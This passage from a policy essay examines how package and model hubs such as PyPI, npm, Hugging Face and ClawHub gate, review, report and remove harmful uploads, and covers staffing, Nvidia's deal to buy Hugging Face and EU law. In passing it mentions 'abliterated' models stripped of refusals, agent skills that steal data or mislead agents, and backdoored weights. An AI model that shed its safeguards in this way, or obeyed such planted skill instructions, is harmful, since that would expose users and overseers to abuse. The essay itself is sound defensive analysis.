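| Warnings | Hugging Face has a "Not For All Audiences" tag | Scripts that load a model by name don't show it |
| No online demo or one-click setup | Hugging Face considered this for a hate-speech model in 2022 | Mostly affects casual users |
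| Age or identity checks | Hubs could use an outside verification service | Little evidence; hubs did not verify contact details in 2024 |

Gated access is weaker than it sounds because the person who uploaded the model usually controls the gate. Transformer found that one of the remaining GLM-5.3 versions required users to accept conditions. An uploader who advertises that a model will answer harmful requests is unlikely to turn many people away. Gorwa and Veale suggest that gating can amount to "friction theatre" when nobody verifies users' contact details.

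Hugging Face learned about the limits of gating in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. The chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the interactive demo. Staff then looked for a licence or form of gating that would limit the model to research use, but couldn't find one, and Hugging Face blocked access completely.

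Independent vetting is more promising. When Llama 2 was released, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses Meta had supplied. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and at first offered it only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities, so a model can still be very useful when access is restricted. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers and can withdraw access. Once vetted users have downloaded weights from a hub, nothing technical stops them from sharing the files.

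Age checks could keep children away from models that generate sexual content, but they wouldn't stop an adult from using one to make images of a colleague. Identity checks could deter some people and help investigators afterwards. They would also expose researchers who have good reason to stay anonymous, and Gorwa and Veale warn that linking accounts to real identities is difficult and potentially problematic.

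The easiest change would be to stop promoting these models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) confirms that the policy lists "unranking" among possible penalties, yet the trending list still included an abliterated model in late October. Removing such models from the list wouldn't affect researchers who already know what they need. Hugging Face could measure the effect by taking some of them off the list for a month and comparing their downloads with those of similar models that stayed on it.

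## Who sets and enforces the rules

Nearly every defence requires somebody with the authority to act and the time to look, whether the task is taking a model off a trending list, confirming a scanner's alert or restoring a package that the scanner wrongly flagged. OpenSSF's *How to Make Programming Language Package Repositories More Secure* (2024) notes that for-profit companies run some large registries, including npm, while non-profits run others, including PyPI. Hugging Face and ClawHub list uploads from almost anyone and moderate them later, though ClawHub now scans first. Linux distributions and app stores have people review software before listing it.

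| | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face and ClawHub | Debian and Apple's App Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone with an account and two-factor login | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account | Debian: vetted developers and people they sponsor. Apple: anyone who pays a yearly fee and passes review |
| Who may remove | A few administrators; trusted reporters can trigger quarantine | GitHub's staff | Each service's staff | Debian's archive team; Apple's staff |
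| Who pays | Donors, sponsors and some organisations with accounts | GitHub, which Microsoft owns | Hugging Face: investors and customers. ClawHub: unclear | Debian: donors. Apple: developers' fees and commissions |
| Who hears appeals | The terms promise no appeal | GitHub | Unclear | Debian: its developers can overrule a decision by vote. Apple: its own review board |

### Many downloads and few comments

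Supporters of open listing argue that a registry with many users needs few rules. They say that anyone can publish without permission, the service costs little to run, and one of its thousands of users will notice a bad upload and warn the rest.

The argument is clearly right about open entry. Debian 13, released in 2025, contains nearly 70,000 packages, while PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects that year. Many of those projects are probably of little use to anyone but their authors, but no committee could have predicted which ones would matter.

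Evidence from ClawHub weakens the claim that users notice problems. In June 2026, 77.86% of its skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Xiong and Zhang found that the median skill had 515 downloads, so a shortage of users doesn't explain the lack of feedback. Even if many of those downloads were automated, many people seem to have installed skills without leaving feedback. Of the readable skills with no feedback, 84% showed signs of a privileged ability, such as running commands.

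Thirteen PyPI users reported the malicious versions of LiteLLM before PyPI blocked the package. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, so a few will look closely even if almost nobody does. An obscure new package on PyPI may have no more attentive users than an obscure skill, so the LiteLLM case doesn't show that PyPI's users are generally more alert.

Obscure malware on PyPI still gets caught, mainly by people who don't use the package. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan new uploads and report what they find. The "community" that protects PyPI is a fairly small group of specialists, many of whom work at companies that benefit from publishing their discoveries. Security companies examine ClawHub too, so the supply of experts can't fully explain the difference between PyPI and ClawHub.

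### What happens to a report

A comment on ClawHub informs only the visitors who read it, while a report on PyPI goes to someone who can stop people from installing the package. PyPI's reporting system also has three features that comments and stars lack.

Some reporters have a recognised role. When PyPI began testing a system that lets programs submit reports in 2024, researchers applied through a form, and PyPI gave those it accepted private instructions. Reports from trusted people now carry extra weight. This makes it harder for a rival to get a package blocked by opening a dozen accounts, and it lets an administrator take even a short message from a known researcher seriously.

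A report with enough support triggers automatic quarantine. JFrog's public description of the skill with the oversized file did not trigger quarantine on ClawHub.

People who report packages to PyPI can learn the outcome. In 2023, PyPI's administrators answered reporters individually, even when several had reported the same package. Under the newer system, PyPI may email the reporter once an administrator has decided. Nobody has measured how much this helps, but researchers who learn that a report was mistaken can adjust the scanner that produced it, and they may stop reporting if they never get a reply.

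None of this replaces staff, because somebody still has to choose the trusted reporters and deal with their reports.

### One safety engineer

Mike Fiedler was PyPI's only full-time safety employee as of May 2026, according to Hopper's *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (2026). PyPI has advertised for a support specialist, who would handle a different kind of request.

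PyPI received more than 2,800 malware reports in the year to mid-2026. At ten minutes each, handling them would take about 470 hours, or a quarter of one person's working year. At an hour each, it would take more than one and a half people working full time. The real average is unknown, but on these figures one engineer can plausibly keep up only if most reports are easy.

The load is also growing. Larson put the number of new projects at more than 900 a day by June 2026, up from about 360 in 2025.

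In May 2023, PyPI suspended new accounts and new projects for a weekend because malicious ones were arriving faster than its administrators could handle them, according to ReversingLabs. Existing maintainers could still publish new versions. Less urgent requests, to take over or keep a project's name, had a backlog that reached nine months. PyPI handled more than 500 of these requests in 2025, and by December it was looking at new ones within a week on average.

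A non-profit also depends on its funders. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security backed by large technology companies, pays for Fiedler's and Larson's jobs. The network company Fastly donates much of the infrastructure that delivers packages, and Anthropic has given $1.5 million. None of these donors can order PyPI to remove a competitor's package, but PyPI would be in trouble if two of them left in the same year.

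PyPI has begun to earn some money of its own. PyPI's *Introducing our new Terms of Service* (2025) explains that the registry needed new terms to offer accounts for organisations. By the end of 2025, 7,742 organisations, including community groups, had these accounts, though they managed only 9,059 projects in total.

### Rules from a single owner

A company that owns a registry can act on a scale that volunteers can't. Within about a year, GitHub ended npm's long-lived tokens, began scanning every new version before release and turned off install scripts by default. Left to decide for themselves, most maintainers would probably have done none of this, as the slow uptake of optional cooldowns suggests. PyPI also imposes rules centrally. It has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, and encouragement alone would not have got every maintainer to turn it on.

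Central decisions can also go badly wrong. In March 2016 npm, then an independent company, took the package name "kik" from a programmer, over his objections, and gave it to the messaging company Kik. He withdrew all his packages in protest. One of them, left-pad, was eleven lines of code for adding spaces to text, and so many other packages depended on it that builds failed around the world until npm restored it a few hours later. Most of the people affected had no connection to the dispute. npm then restricted when developers could withdraw packages that others rely on.

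Wrongful removals of supposed malware are harder to count, since a maintainer with few users may give up without contesting the removal. The best available figure comes from PyPI, which released one of about 140 quarantined projects. This suggests that mistakes are rare when a person looks first. OSV's 157 withdrawn reports show that mistakes can get through without that review.

A platform is also subject to the laws of its owner's country. In 2019, GitHub restricted developers' accounts in Crimea, Iran and Syria to comply with US sanctions, though nobody had accused those developers of uploading anything harmful. Hugging Face is an American company, and Chinese companies make many of the most popular models it hosts, so a change in US policy could force it to remove models for reasons unrelated to safety.

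### Review before listing

Debian lets only approved developers upload packages directly. Newcomers need one of these developers to sponsor their work, and Debian's archive team reviews each package that is new to the collection. These rules block the most common attack on open registries, in which a stranger opens an account and publishes malware the same day, and they would have made ClawHavoc almost impossible.

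Review is much weaker against a patient attacker. In early 2024, somebody who had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a widely used compression program, put a backdoor into two versions of it. Both reached Debian's unstable and testing collections, because Debian's reviewers look hardest at new packages and xz was an old one. A Microsoft engineer from outside Debian found the backdoor after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. The delay before Debian's stable release had protected most users until then.

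Apple shows that review can be quick if the owner pays for it. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in under 24 hours. But it charges developers a yearly fee and takes a share of many sales, and a free registry can do neither. It is also the only judge of its own rules, which has led to years of complaints and lawsuits from developers.

Reviewing every new repository before listing it would not suit Hugging Face. Even at ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 140 people working eight hours every day. Hugging Face could more realistically keep open listing and add a smaller reviewed collection, much as Linux distributions package software that anyone could also download from its author. The company that wants to install Ledgerlab's invoice reader could then limit its machines to the reviewed collection, while researchers continued to use everything.

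### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

Two unnamed people told Reuters in October that the US Justice Department is asking how the deal would affect competition. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment, and such an inquiry doesn't mean it will try to block the deal.

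Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build or run models there. These promises address the competition officials' likely worries but don't cover moderation. The announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation, but it doesn't say who will decide on removals, whether uploaders can appeal, or what outside researchers will be able to see.

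Those questions will matter more under Nvidia because it is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models. Hugging Face's staff would rank and moderate their parent company's uploads alongside its competitors'. Nvidia could gain an advantage by placing a rival's model slightly lower on the trending list, which would be much harder to detect than deleting it.

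npm offers some reassurance. Microsoft has owned it through GitHub since 2020, and the security improvements of the past two years would have been difficult for a small company. Nvidia could do the same for Hugging Face. A thousandth of the purchase price is almost $13 million, more than eight times Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation, and would pay for a substantial review team. But GitHub's removal of the Exchange attack code in 2021 led people to suspect it of protecting Microsoft, and Hugging Face will face similar suspicions whenever it removes a competitor's model. Publishing the reason for each removal would make them easier to answer.

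### Who can overrule a removal

PyPI is strong on reporting but weak on appeals. *New T&C*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, quotes PyPI's older policy, under which enforcement actions "are permanent and there is no basis to reverse a moderation action". The 2025 terms allow the Python Software Foundation to end anyone's access "with or without cause, with or without notice".

Participants in *New T&C* disagreed about how much had changed. One argued that the foundation had the same powers as before. Another replied that the foundation used to have to point to a broken rule and no longer did, which left maintainers "without recourse or appeal".

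Both have a point. The old policy offered no appeal either, but a maintainer could at least argue that no violation had taken place. In practice, PyPI has been more lenient than its terms, since it let the owner of the one restored project correct the problem. That leniency depends on the goodwill of a few people, and a maintainer whose income depends on a package may reasonably want a firmer guarantee. A minimal appeal process would require an answer by a set deadline from someone other than the original decision-maker. PyPI might struggle to provide even that with so few staff, but Hugging Face and GitHub have less excuse not to.

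### What outsiders can check

PyPI reports its security failures in some detail. In 2025 it released incident reports on four security problems, including a mistake of its own that let people keep privileges in an organisation's teams after they should have lost them. In April 2026 it published the results of an outside security audit. According to Larson, the auditors made 14 findings, two of them serious. One flaw let ordinary members of an organisation invite new owners, and the other let people keep their permissions after a project moved to a new owner. PyPI fixed 12 of the problems and explained why it accepted the other two.

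ClawHub now makes less of its data public. When Xiong and Zhang began their study, anyone could download a Git repository containing the registry's skill files and their history. They copied it in March 2026, but by June it was inaccessible, and it remained so on 19 July. ClawHub also stopped providing the text of comments during the same period.

As a result, other researchers may no longer be able to repeat Antiy CERT's count of the ClawHavoc uploads. A more recent archive would probably have given Xiong and Zhang a larger sample for testing the scanners.

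ClawHub may have had a good reason to close its archive of deleted skills, since a public archive would make malware available to anyone. But it could have given vetted researchers access instead. It still publishes its scanners' verdicts on each skill.

### Where the hubs stand on a common yardstick

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) sets out four levels of security for package registries. Level 0 means very little security, and every registry should be working towards at least Level 1, which covers basics such as support for two-factor login. Level 2 adds measures such as malware scanning, and Level 3 includes compulsory two-factor login for all maintainers. A registry can reach different levels in different areas. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency that helped to publish the levels, says they are voluntary.

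PyPI has several Level 3 features, including compulsory two-factor login, short-lived publishing credentials and machine-readable records of malicious packages. The newer services are harder to assign to a level. In the table, "unclear" means only that a service may or may not meet the requirement.

| Area | Hugging Face | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Login and account recovery | Unclear | Partly depends on GitHub accounts; the rest is unclear |
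| Permission to publish | Has one Level 3 feature, short-lived credentials; the rest is unclear | Below Level 3 for skills, which need a stored token |
| General protections | At most Level 1 in September 2025, because strangers could claim deleted names | Has some Level 2 features, including scanning; protection of deleted names is unclear |
| Installation tools | Level 1, because users can pin a model by its hash | Unclear |

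Hugging Face ranks low for general protections because it lets users reuse a deleted package's name and version, which Level 2 forbids. A registry has to meet every requirement of a level, so Hugging Face misses Level 2 even though it scans far more than Level 1 requires. Retiring old names would take Hugging Face much less work than most other improvements.

The levels leave a large gap, however, because they list features without covering how many people read the reports, how fast those people respond or whether a maintainer can appeal. A registry could reach Level 3 with a reporting button that nobody monitors. The levels are also written for code, so they have no requirements for instructions that mislead an agent or for backdoors in weights. A version for hubs would need both, along with a published response time like PyPI's.

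### Legal duties

Some rules are legally binding in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024, including American ones with users in the EU.

Suppose a company in Germany finds a skill that steals its invoices. The registry must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. It must confirm receipt of the report, decide promptly and without bias, and tell the company the outcome. If the registry removes the skill, it must give the publisher a specific reason, say whether software made the decision, and explain how to challenge it. The same duty applies if the registry only makes the skill harder to find, so Hugging Face must also give a European uploader a reason when it "unranks" their model.

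Larger platforms must also let users contest a decision free of charge for at least six months, and they can't leave the answer entirely to software. They must give priority to "trusted flaggers", expert organisations approved by national regulators, which is close to what PyPI built for itself. They must also send their reasons for removals to a public database, where researchers can study them. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from these extra duties. That may include whoever runs ClawHub, but it wouldn't include Hugging Face as part of Nvidia. It is less certain how the act treats PyPI, because the act covers services normally provided for payment.

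The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a hub to scan uploads, and it sets no fixed deadline for removing malware. A hub can become liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, so a clear report from a researcher has legal weight that a scanner's vague "suspicious" label may lack. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their software, but according to its preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market.

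US law requires less of hosts. It generally shields them from liability for what users upload, with exceptions such as copyright, so the Python Software Foundation's *Terms of Service* include a procedure for copyright complaints. An American maintainer whose package is mistakenly removed therefore has to rely mostly on the registry's own rules.

Even in Europe, the law helps most with uploads that are plainly illegal, such as a program that steals passwords. An abliterated model, which has been altered to answer almost any question, may itself be legal, so the hub still has to decide whether to host it.
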